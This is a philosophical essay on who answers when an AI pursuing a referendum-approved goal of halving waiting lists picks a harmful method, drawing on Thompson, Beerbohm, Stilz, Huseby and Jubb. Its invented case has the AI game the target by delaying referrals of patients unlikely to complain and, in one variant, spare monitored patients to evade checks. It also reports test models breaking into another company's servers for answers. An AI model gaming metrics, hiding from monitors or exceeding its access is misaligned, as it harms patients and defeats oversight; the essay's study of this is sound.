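# Who answers for harmful means chosen by an AI pursuing a popular mandate

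## An approved goal, a harmful method and the question of who answers

Elected governments often act on a popular mandate. Voters approve a goal, in a referendum or by electing the party that promised it, and officials treat that approval as authority to pursue it. Voters seldom choose the means, which ministers and civil servants have usually worked out. Governments now give some of that work to AI systems. If such a system reaches the goal by a method that does serious harm, several people and bodies will have played a part in it, and it is not obvious which of them, if any, has to answer for it.

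In an invented example, the waiting-list case, ten million people vote in a referendum, and 54 per cent of them back halving hospital waiting lists within two years. The health ministry buys an AI system from a developer, connects it to the hospitals' booking software and gives it the target. Two years later the lists are half as long. It then emerges that the system met the target by quietly delaying referrals, the requests that family doctors send to specialists, for the patients it predicted were least likely to complain. Patients join the list only when their referrals go through, so the delays shorten the list without any doctor treating anyone. The delays seriously harm two thousand people. The method was not on the ballot, in the ministry's instructions or in the developer's plans.

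AI systems sometimes choose harmful methods that nobody requested. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's servers to get the answers to the test (OpenAI, 2026).

### What "who answers?" can mean

People who ask who is responsible for the delays may mean different things. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, a review of a book by Ibo van de Poel and co-authors, lists five moral senses of the word. Accountability, blameworthiness and liability look back at what happened, while obligation and virtue look forward. Virtue matters least in the waiting-list case. Causation should be added to the list, because judgments about the backward-looking senses usually start with who caused the harm.

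Many people helped cause the harm. If the voters had rejected the target, the ministry had bought no system, or the developer had trained it differently, the patients would probably have seen a specialist in time. But this does little to settle who should answer for the harm. *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* discusses a way to measure how far each contributor is causally responsible for an outcome, but states explicitly that this measure is not yet an account of blame, since it ignores what people intended, knew or foresaw, and whether they had good reasons.

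Blame is moral fault. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, call it culpability and say victims look for it when they want to know whether a harm came from wrong behaviour without justification or excuse.

Liability is the duty to bear the cost, and it can fall on someone who did nothing wrong. A statute might require the ministry to compensate the 2,000 patients whether or not anyone there was at fault, or the purchase contract might require the developer to pay. The patients would be compensated but might still not know whether anybody had wronged them. *Responsibility Gaps*, an overview article, argues that legal remedies in general may leave the moral question unresolved, even when they treat someone as if they were responsible.

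Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office. The actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens insists that consequences must be possible, though they can be as informal as a ruined reputation. He also says that transparency is not enough. If the ministry posted the system's complete booking records online but no particular body had the job of examining them, the ministry would still not be accountable.

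The remaining duty is to prevent a repeat. In *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (2014) proposes that after a disaster an independent investigation should separate individual errors from defects in how the organisation worked. Someone should then name particular people to oversee the structure, monitor it, and change it or recommend changes where necessary. If the same thing happens again, it will be clear whom to blame, even if many people contributed.

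These duties and faults can belong to different parties. Suppose that the minister who bought the system left office before the delays came to light. Her successor must explain them to parliament, though he caused nothing and did nothing wrong. The treasury pays the compensation. Whatever blame there is falls on a mid-ranking official who read a warning in the developer's test report and told nobody. The system's booking decisions were the most direct cause, and a newly appointed safety inspector has the duty to prevent further delays. Thompson thinks that dividing responsibility this way is a problem, at least when it holds people accountable for outcomes they did not really contribute to. Penalties work as incentives only when people could reasonably believe themselves responsible for what is being penalized, and the new minister had no chance to behave better.

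### When someone is to blame

*The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) explains that philosophers usually set two conditions for blame, which are each necessary and together sufficient. The control condition requires that the person acted freely, with adequate control over what they did. The knowledge condition requires that they were suitably aware of what they were doing, which may include awareness of its consequences, its moral significance and the alternatives.

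Some recent work on AI defines control fairly exactly. In *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) count a person as responsible for an outcome if, at some point beforehand, that person had a strategy that would have prevented it whatever everyone else did. This test is too harsh when people lack full information, so in those cases the person must also have known which strategy would work. In their example, Alice holds a long straw and a short one with the ends hidden, and Bob pulls one. In a sense Bob could have avoided the straw he got by pulling the other, but it would be strange to blame him because he didn't know which was which.

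A minister who could have switched the system off, but did not know it was holding back referrals, seems a little like Bob. The likeness may be shallow, because Bob had no way of finding out and the minister could have asked. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, John presses what he thinks is a light switch, but it starts a treadmill Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks an arm. John seems to have an excuse, but he seems to lose it if he threw away the instruction booklet unread or ignored a warning sign above the button. Most philosophers hold that ignorance does not fully excuse a person who is at fault for being ignorant.

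Michael Zimmerman and others make a serious argument against tracing blame for ignorance back to an earlier act so easily. They point out that throwing away a booklet is an act like any other. If blame requires awareness, John is to blame for discarding the booklet only if he knew at the time that this was wrong and might leave him ignorant of something important, or if he was to blame for not knowing that, and so on back. Blame for ignorance would then have to start with a person knowingly doing wrong, which may never have happened in a ministry that bought its software in good faith. Critics reply that requiring conscious awareness excuses too many people who plainly deserve blame, and that it would allow anyone to escape blame simply by not thinking about what they were doing. This reply has some force in the case of an official who watched the waiting lists shrink for two years and never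 asked how.

Responsibility also depends heavily on how precisely someone must foresee a harm. The usual standard is reasonable foreseeability, not actual foresight, but philosophers disagree about what it requires. Some require a belief that exactly the kind of event that occurred might follow, while others require only a belief that someone might get hurt. Probably nobody at the ministry could have predicted that the system would sort patients by their readiness to complain, but it was much easier to predict that a system given a numerical target might meet it by changing who gets counted. Thompson favours the more general test for organisations, arguing that some patterns of fault are so common that any competent official should expect them and take precautions, even without foreseeing a particular subordinate's lapse. It seems fair to extend this reasoning to software, up to a point,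 but an AI system may find a method that no subordinate ever tried, leaving officials no familiar pattern to learn from. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that the opacity of systems that learn from data makes intention, foreseeability and control harder to establish for any individual.

### Responsibility gaps and many hands

Sometimes nobody meets the conditions for blame, or nobody meets them to a degree that fits the harm. Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 for machines that learn. He argued that blame requires knowledge and control, and that people cannot know or control a machine well enough when its behaviour changes as it learns. Later writers have widened the term. *Responsibility Gaps* treats a gap as a mismatch between the responsibility that leading theories can assign and the amount people strongly intuit that somebody ought to bear. A storm that flattens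 a house leaves no gap, because it is not reasonable to expect a culprit, however much the owner may want one. A gap can also be partial, with some people to blame for parts of what happened but less responsibility overall than it seems somebody ought to bear.

Naumov and Tao distinguish two uses of the term. In the first, the actor that would normally answer is not a moral agent, meaning it cannot understand reasons for and against its acts and so cannot fairly be blamed for them. Their examples are children, animals and, often, AI systems. In the second, a group reaches a decision in a way that leaves no single member responsible for the outcome, even if all are competent adults.

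The waiting-list case contains both. For the machine, the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich offers a useful test in *Responsibility Gaps*. There is a gap when a "merely minimal agent" does something, no one is responsible for it, and a human being who had done the same thing would have been responsible. A booking clerk who held back sick people's referrals because the patients seemed unlikely to complain would be to blame. The system did just that and, on the common view that today's AI systems are not moral agents, it makes no sense to blame it. The part of the test still in dispute is whether any human being is to blame in its place.

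There is also a gap in blame among the humans. The referendum passed by 800,000 votes, so no single vote decided the result. The minister pursued a target that the public had set, the developer delivered a product that reached it, and the hospital managers followed the schedule on their screens. Each can point to somebody whose choice mattered more. The same excuses would have been available without a machine if the ministry had divided the work among hundreds of clerks who each saw one fragment of the process. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci note that bureaucracies and companies produced gaps in blame long before machines could learn.

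Political theorists call this older difficulty the problem of many hands. Thompson's classic statement of it, in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), is that because many officials contribute in many ways to the decisions of a modern state, it is "difficult even in principle to identify who is morally responsible" for the results. He still argued for judging officials personally, by what they caused and what they willed. In later work he concedes that the harm may exceed the sum of the individual faults, even after investigators have assigned all the blame they can. The faults behind the delays might be a vague contract clause, a skipped audit and a test report that few people read, which together look small beside 2,000 badly harmed patients. Many hands and responsibility gaps overlap but are not the same, since a committee of three can produce a gap.

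AI increases the number of people who contribute to a decision and makes them harder to identify. A few decades ago, case managers in public agencies dealt with citizens directly and had wide discretion. Drawing on research into public administration, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe how digital systems have moved much of that discretion to programmers and data analysts. Many of these people work for private companies that have no political accountability and may not want to disclose how their products work. Data also pass between agencies, and small errors from several sources can add up to a large one. A patient whose referral never arrived would have to guess whether to complain to the family doctor, the hospital, the ministry or a software company she had never heard of. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci expect gaps in blame to cause practical damage: designers and operators who can count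 on an excuse have less reason to take care, victims are less likely to get compensation, and a frustrated public may settle on a scapegoat.

### The argument from the mandate

A defender of the ministry can reply that in a democracy the voters choose the ends and the government finds the means, and that these voters chose their end by a clear majority. No government asks for separate approval of every method it uses, and no citizen can follow the reasoning of every civil servant who works on a policy. So the government's decisions are legitimate, meaning that it has the right to make and enforce them, even if nobody can reconstruct how the AI system arrived at them. On this argument, opaque reasoning in the service of an approved goal is as acceptable from a machine as it was from officials.

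The argument is right that government would stop if voters had to approve all the means. But the comparison with civil servants is weak on accountability. If a civil servant had devised the delays, parliament could have summoned her, the ministry could have dismissed her, and her colleagues could have asked her what she was thinking. The ministry can switch the system off, but that doesn't hold anyone to account, and the people around the system all have excuses, some of them good. It may turn out that nobody answers for the means used to pursue a goal that voters authorized.

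How bad this is depends on several disputed points, the first being whether approval of the goal covered the method. If it did, the 5.4 million people who voted yes share responsibility. If approval has implied limits, a scheme that cut the lists by keeping sick people off them very likely exceeded those limits. The rival views also disagree about who had control. Individual voters had almost none, officials had some when they delegated the choice of method, and developers had some when they built the system that made it. Perhaps everyone has a sound excuse, and nobody is responsible even though people cast every vote and made every delegation. Whether that is possible is partly a question for formal proof. If it is possible, there is still the question of whether it makes the government less legitimate. One can hold that a government's right to act comes from the vote, and that a harm nobody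 answers for is a misfortune calling for compensation. One can also hold that the government keeps that right only as long as somebody has to answer for how it is used.

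## The view that voters answer because they approved the goal

The 5.4 million people who voted yes set off everything that followed in the waiting-list case. They wanted shorter lists, the minister acted because they asked her to, and the lists got shorter. People who order something done don't usually escape responsibility because there are a lot of them, so the number of voters is a poor reason to look only at officials. None of the voters intended harm, but people often say "we only chose the goal" when they would rather not know how someone else reached it.

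### Voters as accomplices

The political theorist Eric Beerbohm, in *In Our Name* (2012), argues that citizens bear moral responsibility for political injustice because they contribute to it through what they do and fail to do. He accepts that a single vote almost never decides a result. But each vote changes the size of the majority, which affects what the winner can claim a mandate to do. A minister with 54 per cent behind her target can dismiss objections from doctors that might have stopped her with 50.1 per cent.

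Citizens can contribute to an injustice in two roles, which resemble roles in criminal law. They are co-principals if they deliberately act together to bring it about, like two people who plan and carry out a robbery. Far more often they are accessories, who choose representatives who then act unjustly. They thereby sponsor the harmful use of state power, a bit like someone who lends the robbers a car.

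The case for holding voters responsible is stronger when they vote on a goal directly. In an initiative, citizens propose a law and pass it by popular vote instead of leaving the decision to legislators, and Beerbohm holds that if the result is unjust they are co-principals in it. An election also covers dozens of issues, so someone can vote for a party despite disliking its hospital policy, but a yes vote on halving waiting lists shows approval of that goal.

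The yes voters were co-principals in shortening waiting lists, which is not an injustice. The injustice was delaying referrals, which the voters neither chose nor knew about, so they are at most accessories to it.

Beerbohm thinks ignorance does little to excuse accessories. In his view, citizens have a duty to work out rough principles of justice, test them against opposing arguments and vote on them, without relying on party labels or similar shortcuts. They cannot avoid complicity by staying out of politics, since wilful ignorance and inaction can themselves make a person an accessory. This demanding view seems about right for a voter who never wondered whether faster treatment for some might leave others worse off. But someone might vote for an apparently decent candidate who later supports an unjust war that nobody foresaw. She contributed exactly as much as a neighbour who voted for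 the same candidate hoping for the war. The two surely differ in blame, and the difference must come from what they knew or should have known. It is hard to see how any amount of reflection on justice would have led a voter to guess at the referral scheme.

### The state as the citizens' agent

Another argument holds voters responsible even if they did nothing wrong. It is based on Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651), which distinguishes the "actor", who speaks or acts, from the "author", who authorized him to do so. What the actor does with that authority counts as the author's own act. For Hobbes, when subjects set up a sovereign, each subject is the author of everything the sovereign does and can't disown an act afterwards just because he dislikes it.

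John Parrish, in *Collective Responsibility and the State* (2009), and Anna Stilz, in a 2011 article with the same title, give this idea a modern and more limited form. Their versions differ in places, but the shared argument runs roughly like this:

1. People need a state. If everyone interpreted and enforced their own rights, nobody's rights would be secure. Parrish adds that people also need defence, economic coordination and basic services, which only a state can supply.
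2. A state that meets this need well enough acts on its citizens' behalf. For Stilz, "well enough" means that it protects basic liberties, treats citizens as equals, guarantees subsistence and lets them take part in making the law.
3. The authority it holds is general. Citizens do not license each act separately, and an act can bind them even if they opposed it.
4. What an agent does with a principal's authority attaches to the principal, losses included.
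5. So citizens must bear the costs of what their state does, even when the state does wrong.

Both authors apply this to the 2003 invasion of Iraq. They regard the war as illegal, unjust or both, and think that American and British citizens owe a share of the compensation, even those who opposed it. Taxpayers routinely repay money borrowed by governments they voted against, and few of them think this outrageous. If citizens are responsible for their state's ordinary debts, it isn't obvious why they shouldn't also be responsible for the compensation it owes to people it has harmed.

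The referendum hardly matters to this argument, though. Citizens authorise the state by needing it and having good reason to support it, so they would be just as liable if parliament had set the waiting-list target without a referendum. The conclusion also concerns only who bears the cost, and neither Parrish nor Stilz claims that the citizens who pay are to blame. Anyone who thinks that voters should answer because of what they voted for needs a more specific link between the vote and the harm.

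Robert Jubb (2014), in *Participation in and responsibility for state injustices*, doubts that citizens authorise their state. People normally authorise someone by consenting, and citizens have no real chance to refuse their state. Similarly, a defendant who has no say in who defends him, or how, has not authorised his defence. Stilz compares the state to a guardian looking after a child's property, but Jubb thinks this further weakens the case for authorisation, because a child needs a guardian when the child cannot authorise anybody. His criticism applies less to the referendum, because people could have voted no, and nearly half did. Voting for a goal is much closer to ordinary authorisation than being a citizen is, but it covers much less.

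### From the goal to the method

In *How Should Citizens' Collective Liability for State Action be Grounded?* (2017), Robert Huseby grants, for the sake of argument, that the state is the citizens' agent, and asks the narrow question of what an agent can commit a principal to. If I hand my savings to an investor who decides which shares to buy, I keep the gains and accept the losses. But if she turns to insider trading behind my back, she has gone beyond her mandate, and I am not liable for what follows just because I hired her. I have no claim on the profits either.

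Huseby gives two reasons for drawing the line there. If principals had to answer for whatever their agents did, hiring an agent would be so risky that people would give up a very useful arrangement. Well-meaning people would also bear the consequences of others' recklessness or malice. He answers the point that citizens give the state a general power by saying that a general power can still have limits, just as the investor may buy any share she likes but has no licence to commit a crime.

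He also uses the authorisation argument's own premise against it. Parrish and Stilz reason that people authorise the state they have because they do better with a state than without one. But people would also prefer a decent state, one that sincerely tries to act lawfully and justly, to one that only meets the minimum. If the first preference creates the state's authority, the second should limit it. Hobbes allowed for a similar limit in principle, writing in *Leviathan* that people who give a representative "authority without stint" own everything he does, but people who limit him own only what they commissioned.

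Huseby admits that he can't say exactly where the limits lie, and neither can anyone else who thinks the state's mandate has limits. The vagueness hardly matters in the waiting-list case. The referendum question didn't rule out holding back sick people's referrals, but few clients tell an investor not to trade on inside information, and that doesn't permit the investor to do it. Insider trading at least makes the client some money, whereas the delays did not serve the voters' purpose. People presumably backed the target because they wanted patients to see specialists sooner, but the system moved patients from a queue that the ministry counted to one that it didn't.

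The comparison fails in one respect. The investor knows the rules and breaks them, so clearing her client leaves an obvious culprit, whereas nobody at the ministry decided to delay anyone. Huseby suggests in a note that citizens might still be liable if their state acts unjustly or illegally in complete good faith, and *Collective Responsibility for Unjust Wars* (2012) reaches a similar position in criticising Stilz. It concludes that her argument could only cover state acts that are unjustified but excusable. The Iraq war was not one, and there may never have been one. Harm from an AI system could be a rare example if careful officials had no way to anticipate it. Oddly, the more careful the ministry was, the better its excuse and the stronger the case for making the public pay. If the ministry was reckless, it exceeded its mandate, and the public can refuse to pay, at least where the claim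 rests on its having authorised the ministry. Either way, the argument does not show that the voters were at fault.

Jubb also objects that the authorisation argument does not account for secrecy. In the 1980s Shirley Porter, who ran Westminster City Council in London, tried to keep it under Conservative control by selling council homes in marginal wards to wealthier people who were more likely to vote for her party. Her officials moved poorer tenants into unsafe housing or distant boroughs, and refused some people housing altogether. The scheme had its own secret administration inside City Hall. It cost the council over £40 million, and the courts held Porter and her co-conspirators personally liable. Jubb argues that on Stilz's account, British citizens in general would be responsible for the scheme, because Britain was a democracy and housing is a normal task of government. He finds this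 implausible. Citizens were responsible for the general shape of housing policy under Margaret Thatcher, which gave Porter her opportunity, but not for what she did with it, just as a man who leaves his flat to go to work does not become the partner of a burglar who steals his stereo while he is out.

Jubb wants to replace authorisation with participation, an idea he takes from the philosopher Christopher Kutz. On this view, people participate in a wrong when the aims of the project behind it shape what they do, whether or not they approve of the project or make any difference to it. In Jubb's example, George reluctantly takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons, knowing that someone keener would otherwise take it. Georgina studies how disease spreads, and her findings happen to be more useful to the weapons makers than George's. Only George is implicated in the weapons, because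 the military's goals shape his work but not hers.

The yes voters are like George with respect to the target. They are even more like Georgina with respect to the delays, since no plan to delay anyone existed when they voted. I doubt it helps the case against the voters that Porter hid her scheme on purpose, whereas the booking system produced records that anyone at the ministry could have opened.

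Participation depends on whether the voters could have shaped their conduct around the wrong, and they couldn't do that with records they had never seen.

### What the voters were told

All of this assumes that voters approved only the goal. Huseby contrasts the insider-trading investor with a referendum on ethnic cleansing. Citizens who vote for ethnic cleansing have authorised it directly, and he thinks it fair to hold them, or at least some of them, liable, as it would be fair to hold a client liable who had told the investor to trade on inside information. If the ballot paper had proposed to halve waiting lists by holding back referrals for patients who were unlikely to complain, the yes voters would have known what would happen and to whom. They would be liable on Huseby's account and co-principals on Beerbohm's, whether a civil servant or a piece of software had first thought of the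 method.

A warning without details is harder to judge. If the ministry had sent every household a leaflet admitting that the two-year deadline would probably require harsh methods, a reasonable reader might have pictured closed local hospitals, compulsory weekend shifts or higher taxes. A yes vote after this leaflet would cover hardships of roughly that kind but not a scheme for hiding sick people from the count, just as a client who asks for aggressive investing accepts the chance of heavy losses but not of fraud.

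If the leaflet had admitted that some patients might be seriously harmed, the yes voters would have a weaker defence. Most of them would have been accepting a risk on behalf of other people. On the less demanding view of what a person must foresee, they would have known enough to be answerable. But they would be answerable only for risking other people's health, which is less serious than being answerable for the scheme itself. How bad it was to take that risk would depend on the odds of harm and on what the voters stood to gain.

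Voters who received no warning may still have been negligent. Huseby clears the investor's client only on the assumption that the client took "the necessary precautions", and he doesn't spell out what those are. Jubb gives the example of a man who tells a friend a secret and expressly forbids her to repeat it, but she is a known gossip and repeats it anyway. He never authorised the leak, yet others can still reasonably blame him for it, because he should have known better. If a ministry had met an earlier target for emergency departments by keeping patients in ambulances outside the door, a public that gave it another numerical target with no conditions attached should likewise have known better.

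Voters, however, can take fewer precautions than clients, who write their own instructions. A voter can only answer yes or no to a sentence someone else wrote, and cannot add "provided that nobody sick waits longer". When a referendum question lacks limits, the negligence belongs mainly to the people who drafted it. Some of it would shift to the voters if, for example, they could choose between the bare target and the same target with independent doctors checking the referrals, and picked the bare one because it was cheaper. Some would also shift to citizens in an initiative, because the citizens behind the proposal write the text. That seems a better reason for Beerbohm's worry about initiatives than the directness of the vote, though it applies most to the organisers and much less to people who only voted.

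The ballot paper in the waiting-list case did not mention software. If it had, voters who followed the news would have had some reason for caution. The obvious response would have been to ask what limits the ministry planned to set, and it is unclear how much more we can demand of a voter with little influence and limited time.

### People who voted no, or not at all

Under the authorisation argument, the 4.6 million people who voted no answer much as everyone else does. Stilz holds that a state that meets her conditions also acts for citizens who disagree with it. Parrish considers opponents less liable than supporters, but thinks only an irrevocable break with the state would free them entirely. Beerbohm says a person who votes against an unjust representative does not cause the injustice, but is still responsible to the extent that she supports and benefits from the institutions behind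 it.

Huseby would make supporters of an unjust policy pay first where that is practicable. He takes seriously Avia Pasternak's two practical objections, that sorting citizens this way would set them against one another and that it would be very hard to do. A secret ballot makes it harder still, because many supporters will say after a scandal that they voted no. In *Responsible Citizens, Irresponsible States*, Pasternak argues that most citizens of a democracy are not to blame for taking part in their state, though they owe a share of repairing the harm it does.

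Sorting by vote makes sense only if voting yes was wrong, and a comparison from Huseby suggests a way to test this. He imagines two states that consider the same unjust war, of which only one goes ahead. The war's supporters in the peaceful state did no harm, but he thinks they should be at least as liable as the war's opponents in the state that fought. If a neighbouring country held the same referendum on waiting lists and the proposal narrowly failed, its yes voters would have done exactly what the first country's yes voters did, for the same reasons and with the same information. It would be very strange to think that they had done wrong and escaped liability. Unlike supporting an unjust war, supporting shorter waiting lists is not wrong in either country, which suggests that the first country's yes voters were not at fault.

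The vote matters even less on Jubb's view, which is that citizens take part in a state's public wrongs when the state depends on their acceptance of its right to rule. He therefore holds Germans under the Nazis responsible for at least some of the regime's crimes, but not North Koreans for the crimes of a regime that rests on force alone. People on both sides of the waiting-list referendum accepted the ministry's authority and paid for it through their taxes, so those who voted no would also have taken part in the delays if these had been public policy. Nobody outside the ministry did take part, because the delays were hidden.

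People abstain for different reasons. Beerbohm denies that people can avoid responsibility by refusing to vote. Someone who stayed at home because either result suited her has no better excuse than a yes voter, but yes voters have a good excuse, so this counts little against her.

### Whether voters are part of the state

So far voters and the state have been separate parties. A bolder claim is that voters are part of the state, so when it harms someone, they are among those who did it. Holly Lawford-Smith rejected this in *Not in Their Name* (2019), which blames people who work in public services rather than ordinary citizens. In the later *We the People*, Stephanie Collins and Lawford-Smith report that one of them thinks the voting public is usually part of the state that acts and the other thinks it usually isn't. They don't say who holds which view, but the earlier book suggests that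 Lawford-Smith holds the second.

It matters whether voters do a harm or only permit or assist it, because doing it is a stronger ground for blame, though even someone who did it may have an excuse. Collins and Lawford-Smith look at whether the public as a whole controls what the state does, whether it has the unity of a single agent, and whether each voter has some influence. They model control on a reading group that decides together which books to consider and then which one to read. Voters rarely have that much say. At best they have what the literature calls editorial control, like a newspaper editor who seldom rewrites an article but whose reporters know that she could. The optimist of the pair thinks this is enough, while the sceptic finds it too indirect and too dependent on politicians' guesses about what voters want.

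The two agree that the answer varies from state to state, depending on how much discretion officials have and how far citizens reason with one another instead of just counting votes. They also agree that Swiss voters are part of the state, because they vote every three months, their officials have little discretion, and their public debates regularly change decisions.

A referendum on waiting lists resembles Swiss direct democracy, but the voters settled only the target and left the entire method to the ministry. Collins and Lawford-Smith describe neighbours who write a statement together for a town meeting and send one of them to read it out. The statement is still theirs if she chooses the tone of voice, but if she threw it away and read out something of her own, those words would not be theirs. The voters can fairly be said to have authored the decision to halve the lists, but someone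 else chose the delays.

Editorial control is especially hard to find here, even for the optimist. It works because officials expect trouble if they do something the public hates, and that depends on the public finding out. By picking patients who were unlikely to complain, the system removed the signal that might have led voters to intervene.

### Democratic dirty hands

Some may still suspect that the public wanted the result and was happy not to ask about the means. Political philosophers discuss a similar problem under the name "dirty hands". In Michael Walzer's well-known example from 1973, a politician orders the torture of a prisoner who may know where bombs are hidden. Walzer thinks she may be right to give the order but is still guilty. In *Dirty Hands and the Complicity of the Democratic Public* (2013), David Archard asks whether the public in whose name she acts also gets dirty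 hands, and treats authorisation, secrecy and wrongfulness as separate questions. Stephen de Wijze's *The Problem of Democratic Dirty Hands* (2018) also argues that citizens can be complicit.

The case for shared guilt is strongest when the public has a fair idea of what its leaders do and prefers not to hear the details. People who vote for safety by any means, and then express horror at the means, cannot fairly look down on the politician who used them. If she is guilty despite having done the right thing, it seems unfair that those who asked for it and benefited from it should feel no guilt.

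Jubb's arguments limit this view. He says that wanting or benefiting from a wrong does not by itself create a special duty to put it right. A shopkeeper who hopes that someone will unjustly drive out a rival, and then picks up the rival's customers, has not joined in the injustice. By the same reasoning, the public must have done more than enjoy the shorter lists to have such a duty.

The waiting-list case also lacks two things that a dirty-hands case requires. First, the wrong must prevent something worse, but the delays prevented nothing; they made sick people sicker and improved a statistic. Second, someone must have knowingly chosen the wrong, so that there is guilt for the public to share, but nobody knowingly chose the delays when the ministry bought the system and gave it the target.

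The second of these could easily change. If an official tells the minister about the delays after six months, and she keeps quiet because the lists are falling and the public is delighted, she has a guilty secret. If newspapers then report that some referrals have gone missing, and readers shrug because their own appointments came through quickly, the readers start to resemble the public that would rather not know. Their fault would be ignoring the reports, and it would be the same whether they had voted yes, no or not at all.

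Voters can also become answerable for a harm after it has happened. If a client discovers that her investor has been trading on inside information, but keeps the money and renews the contract, she can no longer say that the investor acted without her approval. Similarly, if the public learns how the lists came down and re-elects the government on a promise to leave the system running, it will have approved the method.

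## The view that officials answer because they handed over the choice of means

Officials at the health ministry decided to let software choose how to shorten the lists. They also decided what target to give it, when to switch it on and how closely to watch it. Nobody at the ministry chose to hold back referrals, but on this view, officials who hand over the choice of means answer for the means chosen, whether or not they knew what those would be.

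### Thompson's case for judging officials one by one

In his 1980 article on public officials, Thompson rejects two simpler ways of assigning responsibility before defending his own. One is the hierarchical model, which Max Weber favoured and which puts responsibility on whoever stands highest in the chain of authority. The minister would answer for the delays because she runs the ministry, whatever she did or knew. Wikisum's *Thompson*, student notes on the article, records two objections. Leaders control their subordinates much less than an organisation chart suggests, so it is wrong to hold them morally responsible for everything those people do. Leaders are also strangely willing to accept "full responsibility", because doing so cuts the inquiry short and seldom does them much harm. If the minister says she takes full responsibility and then keeps her job, the public may never find out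 who wrote the contract.

The collective model blames everyone involved, or the institution as a whole. It therefore treats an official who protested against the launch just like one who ignored the protest. In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) does not object to fining an organisation or making it pay compensation, but he thinks it is a mistake to stop there. He criticises the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 because it deliberately blamed no individual, although it interviewed hundreds of people and published a 567-page report. One of its co-chairs later said that a list of culprits would have broken up the commission. Thompson finds the decision understandable, but thinks that an analysis that ignores individual responsibility is a poor guide for later decision makers.

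Thompson himself holds that officials are responsible for an outcome to the extent that something they did or failed to do helped cause it, and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Causation is only a threshold requirement. An oil company executive may have contributed less to a spill than the workers on the rig and still count as one of its most important causes because he neglected his duty. Thompson also recommends describing outcomes narrowly. For example, it may be fairly easy to name the person who cancelled an audit that would have found 2,000 seriously harmed patients, even if it is impossible to name the person who caused the harm.

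### The usual excuses

Suppose a procurement officer drew up the contract for the booking system. She agreed to pay the developer according to how far the lists fell, and did not ask it to show where the patients had gone. She says any of her colleagues would have signed the same contract, which is probably true, because officials are easy to replace. Thompson argues that if this excuse clears her, it also clears each colleague who would have taken her place, so nobody is responsible for a contract that somebody signed. He therefore counts an act as a cause if, with no other sufficient cause present, the result would not have happened without it.

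The student notes record a possible exception for someone who stays in a post to keep out a worse replacement, as the Nazi officer Kurt Gerstein did. The procurement officer could claim this exception if she had fought for the ministry's right to inspect the referral data and knew that her likely successor would not have. She might also say that she only recommended the software and the minister approved it. How far that excuses an adviser depends on how much influence the advice had. A minister buying software she does not understand will probably rely heavily on the person who seems to understand it.

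The hospital manager says referrals were not his job, since he dealt with patients only after they joined the list. This is a decent excuse for someone whose post really is remote from the decision. It would be weaker if he had said nothing after noticing that family doctors in one district had apparently stopped referring anybody.

The minister says she did not know. Thompson rejects ignorance as an excuse when it is deliberate or negligent. It would be deliberate if she had told her staff to bring her only the monthly total so she could later deny knowing the rest. Negligence is harder to judge. Thompson thinks the standard should depend partly on how much is at stake for society and on how well blame would deter similar failures. An official can buy canteen software without asking many questions, but she ought to ask many about software that decides when sick people see a doctor.

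Any of the three might say that they had no choice. Thompson takes this to mean that their options were poor, like those of Aristotle's sea captain, who must throw the cargo overboard or lose the ship. The manager could not rewrite the schedule, but he could report what he saw. On these facts, the minister and the procurement officer are responsible for a lot, and the manager for little.

### Tracing the fault back to the launch

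These replies mostly assume that an official could have learned something by asking. Suppose the minister did ask. She obtained all the booking records and showed them to experts, who found nothing wrong. She could not have predicted the method or understood it once the system was using it. She seems to have lacked both the knowledge and the control that blame requires.

The usual answer is to look for an earlier fault. In *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, Rubel, Castro and Pham retell H. L. A. Hart's story of a ship's captain who gets drunk and wrecks the ship. She may be unable to steer by the time the rocks appear, but that hardly clears her if she chose to drink. Philosophers call this reasoning tracing. Likewise, the minister may have been helpless once the system was running, but only because she launched a system whose methods she could not check.

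For this argument to work, the official must have been free to refuse or delay the launch. She must also have known, or been at fault for not knowing, that nobody could check how the system reached its target and that some ways of reaching it would hurt people. Even then, she is not to blame if she had a good enough reason to take the risk.

Foresight is the most disputed of these. A captain who opens a bottle knows roughly what can happen to a ship, whereas the minister could not have listed the system's options, let alone predicted this one. But someone who gives up the means of finding out how a thing will be done cannot fairly complain that she did not know. It seems enough that she should have expected some harmful shortcut. Officials have less and less excuse for not expecting one after Australia's Robodebt scheme, the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal, and the break-in by OpenAI's test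 models.

Tracing reduces the charge, because the minister is then blamed only for taking a risk. Zimmerman's objection also applies if she sincerely believed she was doing nothing wrong when she approved the launch.

### Careful officials and officials with no choice

Now suppose the minister was careful. She tried the system in one region for six months, barred it from overriding doctors' judgements of urgency, and paid outsiders to look for ways it might cheat. She also had a team of doctors follow a random sample of patients from their first appointment to their treatment. This check would very probably have exposed the scheme, because some patients in the sample would have had a referral but no place on the list. So an official who took every reasonable precaution would probably have caught this method long before two years had passed.

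A fair test of this view needs a harmful method that careful checking would miss. Suppose the system worked out which patients the doctors were following and left those patients' referrals alone. If the trials gave good reason to expect that the system would help far more patients than it hurt, launching it was reasonable, and there is no earlier fault to trace the harm to. One could object that it is negligent to let a machine choose methods it can hide when people's health is at stake, but ministries cannot completely check surgeons or civil servants either, and long waiting lists also make people sicker.

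If the standard of care is raised until somebody has failed to meet it, an official can be blamed even though she did everything a competent person would have done. This is a particular risk if deterrence is allowed to affect the standard. Blaming her is really a way of making her bear the loss, and a compensation fund is a better way to cover it. She must still explain the launch to parliament and stop the system. Tracing reduces the number of cases in which no official is to blame, but it cannot eliminate them.

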